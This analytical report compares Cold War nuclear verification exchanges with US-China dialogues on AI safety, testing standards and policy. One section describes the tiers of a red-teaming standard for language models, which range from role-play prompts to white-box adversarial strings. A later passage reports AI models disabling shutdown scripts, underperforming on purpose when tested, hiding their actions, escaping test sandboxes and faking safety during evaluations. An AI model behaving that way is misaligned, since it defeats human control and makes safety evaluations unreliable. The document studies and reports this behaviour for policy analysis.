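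Mikhail Gorbachev stopped Soviet nuclear testing in August 1985, but Ronald Reagan would not join him. Evgeny Velikhov, a physicist who advised Gorbachev, then suggested that private groups monitor the test sites, according to *How Soviet and US scientists helped end the Cold War nuclear arms race* (2026) by von Hippel, Sagdeev and Cochran, who all took part in the work they describe. At a workshop in Moscow in May 1986, only the Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC), an American environmental group, was free to go ahead. On 28 May, NRDC agreed with the Soviet Academy of Sciences to set up three seismic stations around each country's main test site. NRDC hired university seismologists and expected to spend $2.4 million in the first year, according to its *Nuclear Test Ban Verification Project Status Report* (1986).

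The Americans reached Kazakhstan on 9 July. They started with portable instruments on the surface and later put permanent ones in boreholes about 100 metres deep, where there is less background noise. The stations formed a triangle, each 200 to 300 kilometres from the Soviet site. They recorded higher frequencies than earthquake researchers normally use, because explosions stand out better at those frequencies.

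A Norwegian recording from 1979 shows the advantage of higher frequencies. A distant earthquake masks everything else at low frequencies, but a half-kiloton explosion in Kazakhstan is plainly visible at higher ones. Von Hippel (2013) described the explosion as chemical, whereas the 2026 article calls it nuclear, which suggests that detecting an explosion is easier than identifying its type.

To calibrate the stations, the scientists set off chemical charges of 10 and 20 tonnes in both countries. Amramina and Pilipenko (2018), who wrote a Russian-language history of the project, report that the rock in Kazakhstan absorbs less of a wave's energy than the rock in Nevada, so at the same distance a Soviet explosion produced waves more than twice as large as an equally powerful American one. If analysts had used the Nevada scale and assumed that wave size rises in proportion to yield, they would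 have mistaken a legal Soviet test of 80 kilotons for an illegal one of over 160. Amramina and Pilipenko conclude that the Soviet Union never broke the limit at this site. Both work at the institute that supplied the Soviet team, but American seismologists such as Lynn Sykes had reached the same conclusion.

The project also showed that three stations could detect explosions of about 10 tonnes, far below the treaty limit. Participants told Amramina and Pilipenko that little of this surprised specialists. The project was valuable because it showed politicians what seismology could do, which made it harder to claim that verification was impossible.

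Politicians reacted before the stations had collected much data. On 8 August 1986 the House of Representatives voted to stop funding all but the smallest nuclear tests for a year, which NRDC credited to its project. Negotiators later dropped the measure before it became law. In Columbia University's *Christopher Paine Oral History*, Paine, a congressional aide who worked on the measure, mentions Gorbachev's test moratorium alongside the NRDC agreement. Their effects on the vote are hard to separate, since the stations were there to check the moratorium.

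Neither government fully supported the project. The Soviet defence ministry opposed monitoring agreements with the United States. Velikhov obtained approval before signing, but members of the Politburo, the Communist Party's top committee, objected afterwards. Velikhov later told von Hippel that when Gorbachev asked whether to let the work proceed, he replied that the Americans had already arrived. American officials allowed NRDC to export its instruments but would not let the Soviet seismologists visit the proposed Nevada sites unless they also watched a demonstration of an American measuring method. The Soviet side declined, so its scientists had to choose the sites from documents.

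### The Joint Verification Experiment

The American method, called CORRTEX, uses a cable in a hole close to the bomb. The explosion's shock wave crushes the cable, and the speed at which the cable shortens indicates the yield. The Reagan administration considered it the most accurate method available. Moscow preferred seismic measurements, as did most seismologists in both countries, according to Amramina and Pilipenko. CORRTEX was unreliable below about 75 kilotons, and it cannot detect a secret test because somebody has to install the cable first.

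The American and Soviet governments settled the argument by trying both methods on the same explosions. They agreed to this in principle in September 1987 and announced a plan that December for blasts of 100 to 150 kilotons, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S.-Soviet Pact Calls for Joint Blast Verification System Tests*. Soviet and American technicians then worked together in Nevada for four months. Both countries had specialists and instruments at the first explosion, in Nevada on 17 August 1988, and at the second, in Kazakhstan on 14 September.

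Using both methods on one explosion shows whether they agree. It also helps seismologists measure later tests from far away, because once the cable has given the yield, the seismic record shows how strongly the local rock transmits waves. A new protocol in June 1990 allowed on-site inspections and the use of three seismic stations in the country carrying out the test. The 1974 treaty came into force that year.

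The governments had limited the question to how to measure a test, so they could agree on that while disagreeing about whether anyone should carry one out. In a statement on the day of the first explosion (Reagan Library, 1988), Reagan said that the United States wanted to give the Soviet Union the information it needed to accept CORRTEX, and that nuclear testing had to continue.

The private project's contribution to the official one is less certain. Amramina and Pilipenko think it restarted stalled negotiations and made later joint work possible. The timing fits, since the NRDC and Soviet teams fired calibration charges in Kazakhstan in the same month that the governments agreed in principle. The three stations in the 1990 protocol also resemble NRDC's network.

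Reagan had invited Soviet experts to see CORRTEX in April 1986, a month before NRDC signed its agreement, so the official experiment had separate origins. The Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Joint Verification Experiment* dates cooperation between the two countries' weapons scientists to the official experiment and does not mention NRDC. Von Hippel and colleagues, who had good reason to claim credit, say instead that their influence came through Congress. The private project probably made it easier for Moscow to accept foreign instruments near a test site, but there is little evidence that it gave the governments their method.

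A later experiment by some of the same people shows that a successful measurement may not change a government's position. In negotiations on long-range weapons, the Soviet Union wanted to limit nuclear cruise missiles on ships. American officials objected that inspectors could not tell them from conventional missiles without intrusive checks. In July 1989 Velikhov and NRDC borrowed a Soviet cruiser in the Black Sea carrying a nuclear missile. A Soviet helicopter detected neutrons from the warhead at up to 70 metres. The United States accepted a political limit of 880 such missiles but no verification. The demonstration also revealed a Soviet capability, as a member of the team that built the detector told von Hippel that it had already been flown past American warships.

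### Sharing the idea of a lock

A permissive action link is a coded lock that prevents anyone from detonating a nuclear weapon without authorisation. In the early 1960s the United States shared the basic design with the Soviet Union. Bucknall and colleagues say this was possible because both countries benefited if neither had an accidental or unauthorised launch, and because early locks were simple enough to explain without revealing secrets about the weapons.

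Such a lock does not make a bomb more powerful. A country that understands the idea can design its own lock, so the Americans did not have to inspect a Soviet weapon or show one of theirs. A lock built deep into a warhead would be harder to share, because its designers could hardly explain it without describing the parts around it.

The United States did not give China the same help. Harold Agnew, a former director of the Los Alamos nuclear weapons laboratory, visited China's nuclear test site in the early 1980s as a private citizen. His hosts asked for help with the locks on nuclear weapons. He passed the request to Washington, where officials refused, saying that the treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons did not allow it, according to Hecker (2026), in *A Personal Perspective of U.S.-China Nuclear Science and Security Cooperation*. By 1994 Hecker and his colleagues thought that China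 might have got help from Russia instead. If so, the refusal delayed a safety measure, and the United States lost a chance to learn how China secured its weapons.

RAND also concludes that such cooperation may depend on experts already knowing each other. The Chinese case only partly supports this, because Agnew's contacts got him into the test site but did not persuade officials at home.

### The laboratory exchanges with China

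Siegfried Hecker, who directed Los Alamos from 1986 to 1997, helped start its exchanges with China's nuclear weapons laboratories. His account is detailed, but he was defending a programme he had promoted. The State Department authorised the programme by letter in July 1994. When Hecker planned a visit that year, the physicist Yang Fujia warned him not to mix the roles of scientist and official. The Chinese laboratory could host him directly if he came as a scientist, but he would have to go through the military if he came as an official.

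The Chinese scientists hoped to cooperate on basic research and on making weapons safer, but Washington limited the programme mainly to safeguards (checks that nobody has diverted nuclear material) and to preventing the spread of weapons. Six American departments and offices supervised it. Joint workshops began in 1996, and in June 1998 the two sides spent a week in Beijing demonstrating a complete system for protecting and accounting for nuclear material.

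Such a system relies partly on bookkeeping backed by measurement. If a store starts the month with 100 kilograms of material, receives 20 and ships 15, it should end with 105. If it has only 104, either a measurement was wrong or a kilogram is missing. Instruments can estimate the contents of a container from the radiation it gives off, so inspectors do not have to open it. The technique protects material in any country without revealing how to design a warhead.

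The programme collapsed over allegations of Chinese espionage that had little to do with safeguards. In 1995 a Chinese informant gave the CIA evidence that China held secret information about American warheads. A congressional committee under Christopher Cox took up the matter in 1998 and concluded that China had stolen design information. In March 1999 newspapers reported a breach at Los Alamos, and the laboratory dismissed one of its scientists, Wen Ho Lee. Prosecutors never charged him with espionage, but he later pleaded guilty to one count of mishandling restricted information. Hecker considers his security violations egregious.

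A review panel under Admiral David Jeremiah found that China had obtained classified information through espionage and that this had probably sped up its weapons work, though more by informing Chinese designs than by letting China copy American ones. The panel also asked for a separate assessment of the laboratory contacts, noting their possible value for safety. Congress and the administration ignored that advice, and China cut off contact too. Hecker says nobody has ever proved the allegations of Chinese espionage at Los Alamos.

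An attempt to restart the programme failed over the wording of a letter. China's General Qian Shaojun wanted it to state that the earlier cooperation had been legal and mutually beneficial, but Linton Brooks, the American official in charge of the weapons laboratories, could get agreement only on "legal". According to Hecker, the Cox report had also hurt the Chinese scientists, because the Chinese public came to believe that they had copied their bombs.

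The Americans benefited, at least by Hecker's account. Three of the five Americans who toured the Chinese test site in 1990 had links to intelligence analysis, and the 1994 visitors learned more about China's weapons laboratories than the United States had ever been told. But during the 1994 visit, their hosts' organisation exploded a nuclear device without telling them.

Cooperation with China's civilian nuclear institute resumed, and before the 2008 Beijing Olympics the two countries improved security at 11 facilities holding radioactive material. *Technical Cooperation on Nuclear Risk Reduction with China* (Brandt and Hecker, 2023) describes an unofficial Stanford programme with Chinese experts that ran from 2014 to 2020. NTI co-hosted another unofficial meeting near Beijing in July 2026, after official engagement on nuclear security had broken down (NTI, 2026).

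### Which conditions carry over to AI evaluation

| Case | What the two sides could measure | Decision waiting for a result | Official consent | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seismic stations, from 1986 | Ground waves | Whether to join a test moratorium | Given reluctantly on both sides | Public proof that monitoring worked |
| Joint Verification Experiment, 1988 | Explosive yield | Ratification of the 1974 treaty | Full | Treaty in force in 1990 |
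| Black Sea experiment, 1989 | Radiation from a warhead | Limits on naval missiles | Soviet | Limit without verification |
| Weapon locks, early 1960s | Nothing | None | American | Basic design shared |
| US-China laboratories, 1994–1999 | Amount of nuclear material | None | Withdrawn after the spy scandal | Programme ended |

Five cases cannot prove that any condition is necessary, but they suggest that having a measurable quantity is not enough to sustain an exchange. The laboratories in China lost their programme even though they had one, and the Americans were able to share the locks without one. A measurable quantity matters most when two sides want to compare results.

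*Science and Politics in Early Nuclear Test Ban Negotiations* (Barth, 1998) describes how scientists at a technical conference in the late 1950s split along national lines over instruments and data, even though an explosion has only one yield, whoever measures it. A seismologist who estimates that yield at 120 kilotons, give or take 20%, can say that the true figure is probably between 96 and 144, and so below the limit. The margin of error on an AI test doesn't give the same assurance. An AI model has no single capability score, because the result depends on elicitation, and a better method could raise the score well beyond that margin.

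The closest equivalent to a calibration explosion in AI is the comparison on shared open-weight models described earlier. One calibration remains useful for decades because the rock under a test site stays the same, but AI developers replace their models within months. The Joint Verification Experiment took nine months from its announcement to its last explosion, which would be a long time in AI. So two governments would do better to agree on a repeatable procedure than to negotiate over a single set of scores.

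The 1988 experiment had a purpose and an end point because a decision was pending. The treaty already set a limit of 150 kilotons, and the diplomats needed only a way to check it. The official US-China dialogue on AI could give an evaluation exchange a similar purpose, but the two governments have not published a capability limit for a test to check. Without one, an exchange would resemble the laboratory programme, which produced useful techniques, but no agreement depended on it when the scandal came. Sharing a simple precaution, such as requiring two people to approve any copying of a model's parameters, needs no pending agreement and is closer to the case of the locks.

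Official consent would be more complicated for AI because private companies own most of the leading models. NRDC needed export permits and visas, and an exchange on unreleased models would need the developers' permission as well. Open-weight models would not require that permission, though governments could still refuse visas. Governments may also withdraw consent over unrelated accusations, as the safeguards experts found in 1999. Before an AI testing exchange begins, its organisers could ask both governments to state in writing that it is legal and what each expects to gain, since Brooks and Qian could not settle that wording afterwards.

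## Whether the exchanges reach technical standards

Organisations that want to repeat each other's tests often write the procedure into a technical standard. Several participants in the AI dialogues also hold posts in standards bodies, so they could use what they hear at a meeting when drafting a standard. But no public evidence ties any particular testing standard to a dialogue, and the best-known standards probably originated elsewhere.

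### From proposal to vote

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) jointly publish the most relevant series of standards, ISO/IEC 42119 on AI testing. Their members are national standards bodies, including those of China and the United States.

Work on a standard starts with a proposal. *Artificial intelligence — Testing of AI — Part 8*, an entry on the website of the British standards body BSI, records the proposal for a planned document on systems that answer text prompts with text. If enough national bodies support a proposal, experts from their countries write a draft in a working group. According to ISO, the group for Part 8 has prepared a draft.

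The national bodies then vote. Voting on the final draft of ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Testing of AI — Part 2* (2025), an overview of AI testing, ran from 9 June to 4 August 2025, and ISO published the finished document that November. According to a notice on the draft, national regulations may later refer to such standards, which is one reason governments care about the wording.

A dialogue has no vote in this process, so its ideas have to come in through other people. A participant who also sits in a working group can argue there for a method discussed at a dialogue meeting. Delegates who have already compared their definitions can save the drafters some confusion. Participants can also pass on finished text, such as the 22 practices for testing military AI. Borrowed text is the easiest of these contributions to detect, because an unusual phrase or number would appear in both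 documents. A meeting that only changes a participant's mind about which tests matter leaves no matching text to find.

### Signatories with standards posts

Several signatories listed on the IDAIS site could play this part. Sebastian Hallensleben signed the Venice statement of September 2024 as chair of JTC 21. This committee of two European standards organisations, CEN and CENELEC, writes European standards to support the EU's AI Act.

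The European Commission set the committee's subjects five months before IDAIS first met. In May 2023 it asked for standards on ten aspects of AI systems, including risk management, accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, according to The European Files. The Venice discussions could still have affected the details of a standard, but the committee's work could just as plausibly have influenced the discussions. The Venice signatories asked states to make their safety frameworks commensurable, and the chair of a standards committee would have known better than most of them how hard that is.

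The two CAICT officials who signed in Shanghai in July 2025 were Wei Kai, who directs its AI institute, and Hu Naying, who works there on safety and governance. Both chair groups in the Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance (AIIA), for which CAICT provides the secretariat.

On 26 July, the day after the Shanghai meeting ended, CAICT's president released a new version of the alliance's safety commitments. ITHome, a Chinese technology news site, reports that it added preventing frontier risks and strengthening international cooperation to the December 2024 version. The timing is weak evidence that the meeting influenced the text, because CAICT released it with Tsinghua University, the Shanghai AI Laboratory and others, and they are unlikely to have agreed on it overnight. The text is also a set of company commitments, not a test procedure. In the preface to a January 2026 report on AI safety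 governance, CAICT says the report built on CAICT's own earlier papers, going back to 2021.

Hu has other international contacts. She contributed to the World Internet Conference's *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance*, as did people from the University of Cambridge and the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body. If a foreign idea about testing appeared in a CAICT document, IDAIS would be only one possible source.

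Singapore is a similar case. Ong Chen Hui, who signed in Venice, is an assistant chief executive of IMDA, the agency behind the red-teaming challenges. IMDA's *Starter Kit for Testing LLM-Based Applications for Safety and Reliability* (2026) sets out voluntary guidelines for testing apps built on language models. IMDA credits a pilot in which over 30 companies tested real systems, a public consultation with feedback from more than 60 companies, and experts from two other government agencies. These sources are enough to explain a practical testing guide, even if the Venice meeting had no influence on it.

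Ya-Qin Zhang, one of the founders of IDAIS, has made the broadest claim of influence. According to FAR.AI's *Scientists Call for Global AI Safety Preparedness to Avert Catastrophic Risks* (2024), he said in 2024 that many governments, including China's, had drawn on IDAIS statements for policies and regulations, though he did not name a standard in that remark.

### Chinese authors and American reviewers

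The World Digital Technology Academy (WDTA), a non-governmental organisation, has published testing standards that staff from both Chinese and American companies contributed to. It released the first two in April 2024 at a UN meeting in Geneva. *Generative AI Application Security Testing and Validation Standard* (2024) covers applications, and *Large Language Model Security Testing Method* (2024) covers the models themselves.

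The second document is essentially a procedure for red teaming. Testers prepare at least 1,000 prompts, divided into four levels by how much the attacker knows. They send the prompts to the model and count how many replies contain risky content. The weights in the table are examples from the standard, and testers may choose others.

| Level | What the attacker has | Typical attack | Minimum prompts | Weight if the model is closed | Weight if the model is open |
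|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| L1, random | No special knowledge | Ordinary questions, reworded in bulk | 450 | 40% | 40% |
| L2, blind-box | Knowledge of common tricks | Role play, or a request hidden inside a story | 450 | 40% | 40% |
| L3, black-box | The model's replies | Rewriting a prompt until it works | 100 | 20% | 10% |
| L4, white-box | The model's parameters | Calculating a string of text that makes a harmful reply likely | 100 | 0% | 10% |

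The weighted average of the four success rates is *R*, and the model's score is 100% minus *R*. A score of 90 or more counts as "Outstanding", 80 to 90 as "Good", 60 to 80 as "Qualified", and anything lower as "Normal".

Suppose attacks on a closed model succeed 2% of the time at L1, 10% at L2 and 20% at L3. *R* is then 0.4 × 2 + 0.4 × 10 + 0.2 × 20, or 8.8%, and the model scores 91.2. If the developer releases the parameters and L4 attacks succeed 90% of the time, *R* rises to 15.8% and the score falls to 84.2. The model is still rated "Good", although anyone who downloads it and knows the L4 technique can nearly always get a harmful reply. An average is therefore more useful to a developer with many casual users than to one worried about a few skilled attackers.

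A model can also score 100 by refusing every prompt, because it then produces no risky content. The standard defines a separate refusal rate, but this does not affect the score, and testers do not have to check how often a model refuses harmless questions.

The standard's sample sizes are also too small for its stated precision. If 10% of attacks on a model succeed, the standard requires 643 prompts to estimate that rate to within a fifth (2 percentage points) with 95% confidence. The usual formula gives about 864 (1.96² × 0.1 × 0.9 / 0.02²), and 643 prompts give only about 91% confidence.

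The standard deliberately leaves the definition of risk open, because laws and cultures differ. A Chinese laboratory could therefore use prompts about forbidden political content, and an American one could use requests for help with cyberattacks. This is close to the interoperable methods that the digital economy delegates preferred to uniform standards. But a reader would learn very little from two "Outstanding" scores unless both laboratories published what they had tested for.

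The division of labour was uneven. All 17 lead authors worked for Ant Group, a Chinese financial technology company. The working group's co-chairs included an employee of OpenAI and one of Anthropic, and the reviewers included people from Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and American universities. The list does not show how much of the text any reviewer changed. The acknowledgements misspell Anthropic's name, so the company's staff may not have read the final version closely.

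The standard lists only one required reference, the AI Risk Management Framework from NIST, the American standards agency, which a Chinese team could have found on NIST's website. Still, the project shows that staff at Chinese and American companies can put their names to a fairly detailed procedure for attacking language models, a kind of procedure that no published text from the dialogues contains.

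The academy has since added a standard for AI agents, released in Geneva on 11 July 2025, according to TechIntelPro's *WDTA Unveils AI STR Series for Secure Single AI Agent Testing* (2025). AntTech's *What Is the New AI Agent Safety Testing Standard*, from Ant Group's technology blog, says that Ant Group, Tsinghua University and China Telecom led its development. The methods include inspecting an agent's network traffic and feeding faulty input to its tools to see what fails.

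It is unclear who uses these standards. They are not binding, and a company does not necessarily run a test that its employee reviewed. The standards could influence official Chinese guidance through people who work on both. A TC260 draft guide from January 2026 on the safe use of AI lists Ant Group among the organisations that drafted it and 林冠辰 among the individuals. An Ant Group employee with the same name, Guanchen Lin, is one of the WDTA standard's lead authors. If this is the same person, he could have drawn on his experience of the earlier standard, but that would not prove that the guide took any text from it.

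### The ISO/IEC work on red teaming

ISO and IEC are preparing their own red-teaming document as Part 7 of the testing series. DIN, the German standards body, gives the project's start date as 15 April 2025 and lists it as an approved work item, which is an early stage. A joint working group of two subcommittees, SC 42 for AI and SC 7 for software engineering, is responsible for it. The American National Standards Institute runs the secretariat of SC 42, so it organises the work but does not decide what the documents say.

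ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Testing of AI — Part 7* will cover terminology, risks, lines of attack, and how to plan and carry out a red-teaming assessment. Part 8 will build on Part 7. Like Part 2, Part 7 follows ISO/IEC 29119, an older series on software testing, so its method comes largely from software engineering, where testers have long recorded what they planned, what they did and what failed.

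Some of the vocabulary also appears in the dialogues. *Artificial intelligence — Testing of AI — Part 2*, iTeh Standards' sales page for the document, says standardized test records can support "safety cases", the term for the analysis that the Venice signatories wanted from developers. This is weak evidence of a link, because engineers in the nuclear and rail industries wrote safety cases long before anyone applied the term to language models.

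Even a finished red-teaming standard would cover only some of the testing that the IDAIS signatories want. Anyone can buy an ISO document (Part 2 costs 159 Swiss francs), so a standard for testing whether a model helps with biological weapons would have to leave out the questions and the elicitation methods. It could still cover layers such as the procedure, which are fairly safe to share according to the leak analyses.

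### What TC260's third framework says

*AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0*, released by the cybersecurity standards committee TC260 on 14 September 2026, warns that, to complete a task, models may acquire system permissions and outside resources without authorisation. It also warns that they may deceive evaluators, hide their real abilities or refuse a user's instructions.

A box in the text gives examples attributed to industry reports. Some models disabled the script meant to shut them down. Others noticed that they were being tested and, to get a more favourable result, deliberately performed worse or concealed what they had done. Some broke out of isolated test environments to improve their scores and intruded into real systems outside. TC260 concludes that such behaviour challenges the validity of safety evaluations as well as human control.

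All this is close to what the Shanghai signatories had said about deception a year earlier. Version 1.0, from September 2024, said that future AI might obtain outside resources, copy itself, become self-aware and seek power, according to The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control*. Its points about self-copying and seeking power resemble red lines that the Beijing signatories had proposed six months before.

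TC260 moved in the opposite direction in its other work from the same period. An early technical document for its standard on generative AI mentioned deception, self-replication, and help with malware and with biological or chemical weapons. The drafters removed this passage from the draft national standard, released around spring 2024, and the final version of April 2025 also omits it, according to *AI Safety in China #21*, an issue of Concordia AI's newsletter. At about the time of the Beijing meeting, TC260 was therefore taking frontier risks out of the document that Chinese companies have to follow. If the dialogues influenced the committee at all, they affected its general warnings more than its tests.

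Domestic factors explain most of China's AI Safety Governance Framework. Xinhua's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026) reports that TC260 organised research institutes and companies to write it under the guidance of the Cyberspace Administration of China, and mentions no dialogue. Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* argues that the regulator uses the yearly updates to keep its influence over AI policy, which gives it a reason to add new risks each time.

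In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face's systems, and in August a Chinese model, Moonshot's Kimi K3, got round the restrictions of a British test environment. Some weeks before the Shanghai meeting, a team at Fudan University had described a subtler problem, "evaluation faking", in which models behave more safely when they detect a test. A Fudan professor then signed the Shanghai statement, so the dialogue may have got this idea from Chinese research.

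The Carnegie Endowment interprets version 2.0 of the framework as reflecting how China's technical experts and policy advisers understand AI risks. Some of those experts have attended dialogues, so the dialogues may have influenced the framework indirectly. The Standard, a Hong Kong newspaper, reports that China has begun drafting a mandatory national standard on the safety of AI agents, which may provide a better test of influence. Unlike the framework, a mandatory standard has to specify what companies must do. If it includes an unusual test condition that delegates had already written down in a dialogue, that would be much stronger evidence of influence than anything in the framework.

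### Whether standards bodies need a side channel

One view is that the unofficial exchanges do not reach technical standards. American and Chinese experts can already meet in SC 42, where their countries vote on the same drafts, and the red-teaming project began through the normal process there. Zheng (2025) reported for China Daily that more than 200 delegates from international organisations, governments, universities and companies attended a forum on AI standards in Shanghai on 26 July 2025. On this view, a private meeting to settle the same questions would duplicate this work and leave out the smaller countries that also have a vote.

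The opposing view is that the official process is too slow. JTC 21 received its request in May 2023, and in October 2025 CEN and CENELEC (2025) adopted an "exceptional package of measures" to speed up the standards. Claude Mythos and GPT-5.5 appeared within about a year of the start of the ISO/IEC red-teaming project. A small group could test a procedure on current models, find out what goes wrong and pass the results to a working group, which would then have evidence to discuss rather than only opinions.

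The dialogues tend to be slow, however. Brookings and Tsinghua took years to define a few dozen terms. The government institutes' joint tests moved faster, but those were exercises with engineers and code. The tests' eight points of agreement would also be more useful to someone drafting a standard than most joint statements.

The better argument for a side channel is that some subjects are hard for a standards committee to handle. National delegations have positions to defend, and anything they agree on becomes public. Experts in a closed meeting can say that they do not yet know how to test for deception, or that their last attempt failed. Siddiqui and colleagues recommend standards talks through either existing bodies or new ones. The existing bodies seem sufficient for reliability, where the two countries already agree.

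### Standards that favour home firms

A government can also help its own companies through its choice of scoring rule in a testing standard. In the WDTA example, the same model drops from "Outstanding" to "Good" when its developer releases the parameters. That rule would favour countries whose leading companies keep their models closed over countries whose companies release them. The lead authors came from China, where most of the leading developers release open models, so the rule is hard to explain as favouritism. Other countries could still be suspicious if a national delegation proposed the same rule at ISO.

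China's standard for generative AI services is a more practical obstacle. It lists 31 risks, starting with a group that covers violations of "core socialist values". The standard is officially only recommended, but companies have to submit keyword lists and test questions based on it when they register a service, according to Concordia AI's newsletter. A foreign company would have to learn from scratch what the regulator will object to, which staff at Chinese companies already know. *Cybersecurity Technology*, an English translation of the standard by CSET, a Georgetown University research centre, includes a note expressing doubt about how far the stricter measures can be enforced in such a competitive industry. Weak enforcement would not help a foreign company much if officials could still choose to apply the rules to it.

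The third TC260 framework treats trade policy as a safety issue more openly. It lists export controls and other "unilateral coercive measures" by certain countries as a safety risk because they can cut off supplies of chips and software. Losing a supplier can make a system less reliable. But if an international test marked products down for depending on foreign chips that a government might restrict, it would mainly penalise American suppliers, and the United States would be very unlikely to vote for it.

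Companies as well as countries have interests in the standards. A complaint to the European Ombudsman raised questions about transparency and the range of experts in JTC 21. Large companies can afford to send employees to years of committee meetings, so a standard may favour big firms from several countries over small ones. Dialogues that bring in company staff, as the digital economy delegates recommended, would face the same problem.

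Drafters could check for bias of either kind before a vote by applying the proposed scoring rule, and one or two reasonable alternatives, to the same set of American, Chinese and European models. If one country's models score much higher or lower under one rule than under the others, that rule's supporters should have to explain what danger it measures that the others miss. An unofficial group could run a first trial before a working group starts.

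## Whether the exchanges reach government policy

Policy is easier to influence than technical standards, because a president can adopt an idea from a dialogue in one sentence of a speech, without the drafts and votes that a standard needs. The influence is also harder to trace, because such a sentence leaves few records. Several people involved in the dialogues say their work reached governments. Official US-China talks on AI resumed in 2026, so there are now more government statements to compare with these claims.

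### What would count as influence

Four kinds of evidence would support a claim of influence:

- The idea came up in the dialogue before it appeared in government.
- A participant, or someone whom a participant briefed, took it to officials.
- An official text repeats it, preferably with an unusual phrase or number.
- An official who worked on the decision says where the idea came from.

An official crediting the dialogues would be the strongest evidence, but officials seldom have a reason to credit private citizens. Similar wording is weak evidence by itself because either side may have borrowed it from the other. On 19 May 2026 a Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson, Guo Jiakun, said the two countries should ensure that AI "better serves the progress of human civilization", according to TAG24's *Beijing urges US to work with China to promote AI governance*. A month later the Tsinghua report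 by Xiao and colleagues, which describes the dialogue with Brookings, used nearly the same sentence. Without the dates, a reader might think the ministry had borrowed it from the unofficial experts.

A participant who says a dialogue helped is making a weaker claim than one who says nothing would have happened without it. Suppose a dialogue and two other developments each had an independent 60% chance of putting AI on a summit agenda. The chance that AI reaches the agenda is about 94% (1 − 0.4³), and without the dialogue it is still 84%. The dialogue raised the chance by about 10 percentage points, but a participant who called it indispensable would probably be wrong.

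### AI on the Biden-Xi agenda in 2023

An anonymous former official told DefenseScoop that AI would probably not have reached Joe Biden and Xi Jinping's agenda in 2023 without Track 2 talks. When the two presidents met on 15 November that year, they announced a government dialogue on AI that could cover the "risks of advanced AI systems" and ways to improve "AI safety", according to the newsletter AI Safety in China.

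The order of events is consistent with the former official's group having put AI on the agenda. The group had been discussing AI since about 2018, and its American members later briefed the Pentagon around at least one session, so they had a way to pass ideas on. But the group worked on autonomous weapons, while the announcement referred more broadly to advanced AI and safety. That language is closer to the first IDAIS statement, published two weeks earlier, or to the Geneva meetings of Western companies and Chinese experts, whose organiser had informed the White House. So even if unofficial talks put AI on the agenda, they may not have been this group's.

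The two governments also had many other reasons to discuss AI that autumn. ChatGPT had taken many governments by surprise a year earlier. Biden had just signed his executive order on AI, Xi had announced a Global AI Governance Initiative in October, and both countries had attended the British AI Safety Summit at the start of November. The former official may well be right that the talks helped, but the stronger claim rests only on that official's opinion of his or her own work.

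### What governments took from IDAIS

Ya-Qin Zhang made a broader claim, that many governments, including China's, had drawn on IDAIS statements for policies and regulations. This is harder to check because he named no regulation in that remark. The best candidate is the first version of TC260's framework, which mentioned self-copying and power-seeking six months after the IDAIS red lines did.

Some people involved in the dialogues could have carried the ideas into government. Xue Lan, who has signed IDAIS statements, has chaired a government committee of experts on AI governance. Sheehan's account of how concern about extreme risks spread from elite scientists to Chinese policymakers makes this route plausible.

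However, at about the time of the 2023 summit, Shanghai and Guangdong announced policies on large models and artificial general intelligence. These included provisions on model testing and early warning of risks, according to AI Safety in China. IDAIS had held its first meeting only weeks before, which probably left too little time to influence the policies, and it did not propose early-warning thresholds until September 2024. A local government therefore seems to have had the idea of early warning first, at least in outline.

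Zhang may know of internal discussions that were never made public. His claim would be much stronger if he named one regulation and the clause in it that came from IDAIS. There is even less evidence about governments other than China's.

### Human control of nuclear weapons

In Lima in November 2024, Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. In mid-2026, Asia Society still described this as the only concrete understanding on AI between the two countries. Andrew Forrest, who funds the Brookings-Tsinghua dialogue, credited its glossary with helping to bring about the agreement.

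The dialogue took up the subject early. Its first scenarios included AI and nuclear weapons, and the glossary teams discussed the meaning of "meaningful human control". Tsinghua CISS does research for Chinese ministries, so the Chinese side had a route into government. The presidents' phrase "human control" also resembles the glossary term, but diplomats at the UN had already been using that term for about a decade in debates about autonomous weapons.

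The main difficulty is that the policy was not new. The Pentagon had already promised in its 2022 Nuclear Posture Review to keep a human "in the loop" for decisions on using nuclear weapons. MacCarthy and Schonander point out that the two governments negotiated only when and how to announce what each already wanted.

Official talks can also explain the announcement. AI Safety in China's *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic* credits a later agreement to the governments' own meeting in May 2024, and Kimmel recalls that the two sides worked on nuclear command and control that year. The unofficial experts probably made the subject more familiar to both governments, though no official seems to have said so publicly. The agreement set no test and no means of checking compliance, so it is also little evidence that governments adopt testing methods from such dialogues.

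### The official talks from Geneva to Shenzhen

At the May 2024 meeting in Geneva, Tarun Chhabra of the White House and Seth Center of the State Department led the American delegation, and the Chinese foreign ministry's department for North America and Oceania led the Chinese one. MacCarthy and Schonander say the Americans brought technical experts and the Chinese brought political officials, so the discussion drifted into politics and trade. Asia Society describes both delegations as generalists and says the meeting sorely lacked technical expertise. Both accounts may be partly right, since an official can know a lot about AI without working for an agency that tests models.

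The channel did not continue after the American administration changed in January 2025. Asia Society mainly blames the lack of institutions behind it. The new administration may also have been less interested in the subject; the student essay in China Focus says it moved decisively from AI governance to deregulation. Xiao finds it remarkable that the two leading AI powers went more than two years without official talks on the subject.

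Unofficial meetings continued throughout the gap but did not end it. MacCarthy and Schonander date the turning point to 7 April 2026, when Anthropic announced Claude Mythos and restricted access to it. Geopolitechs' *Is Mythos Restarting U.S.-China AI Safety Dialogue?* reports that one month later, reporters were asking the Chinese foreign ministry about plans for official talks. The timing suggests that the new model gave the two governments a reason to talk, though the earlier meetings may have helped prepare them.

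Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed to open a dialogue during Trump's visit to Beijing on 13–15 May. The US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, spoke of a "protocol" to keep powerful models away from non-state actors. South China Morning Post's *China and US to hold dialogue on AI governance, Beijing confirms* (2026) also names terrorists and criminal gangs as a shared concern. Beijing formally announced the dialogue, but Asia Society noted some weeks later that Washington had still not issued its own statement.

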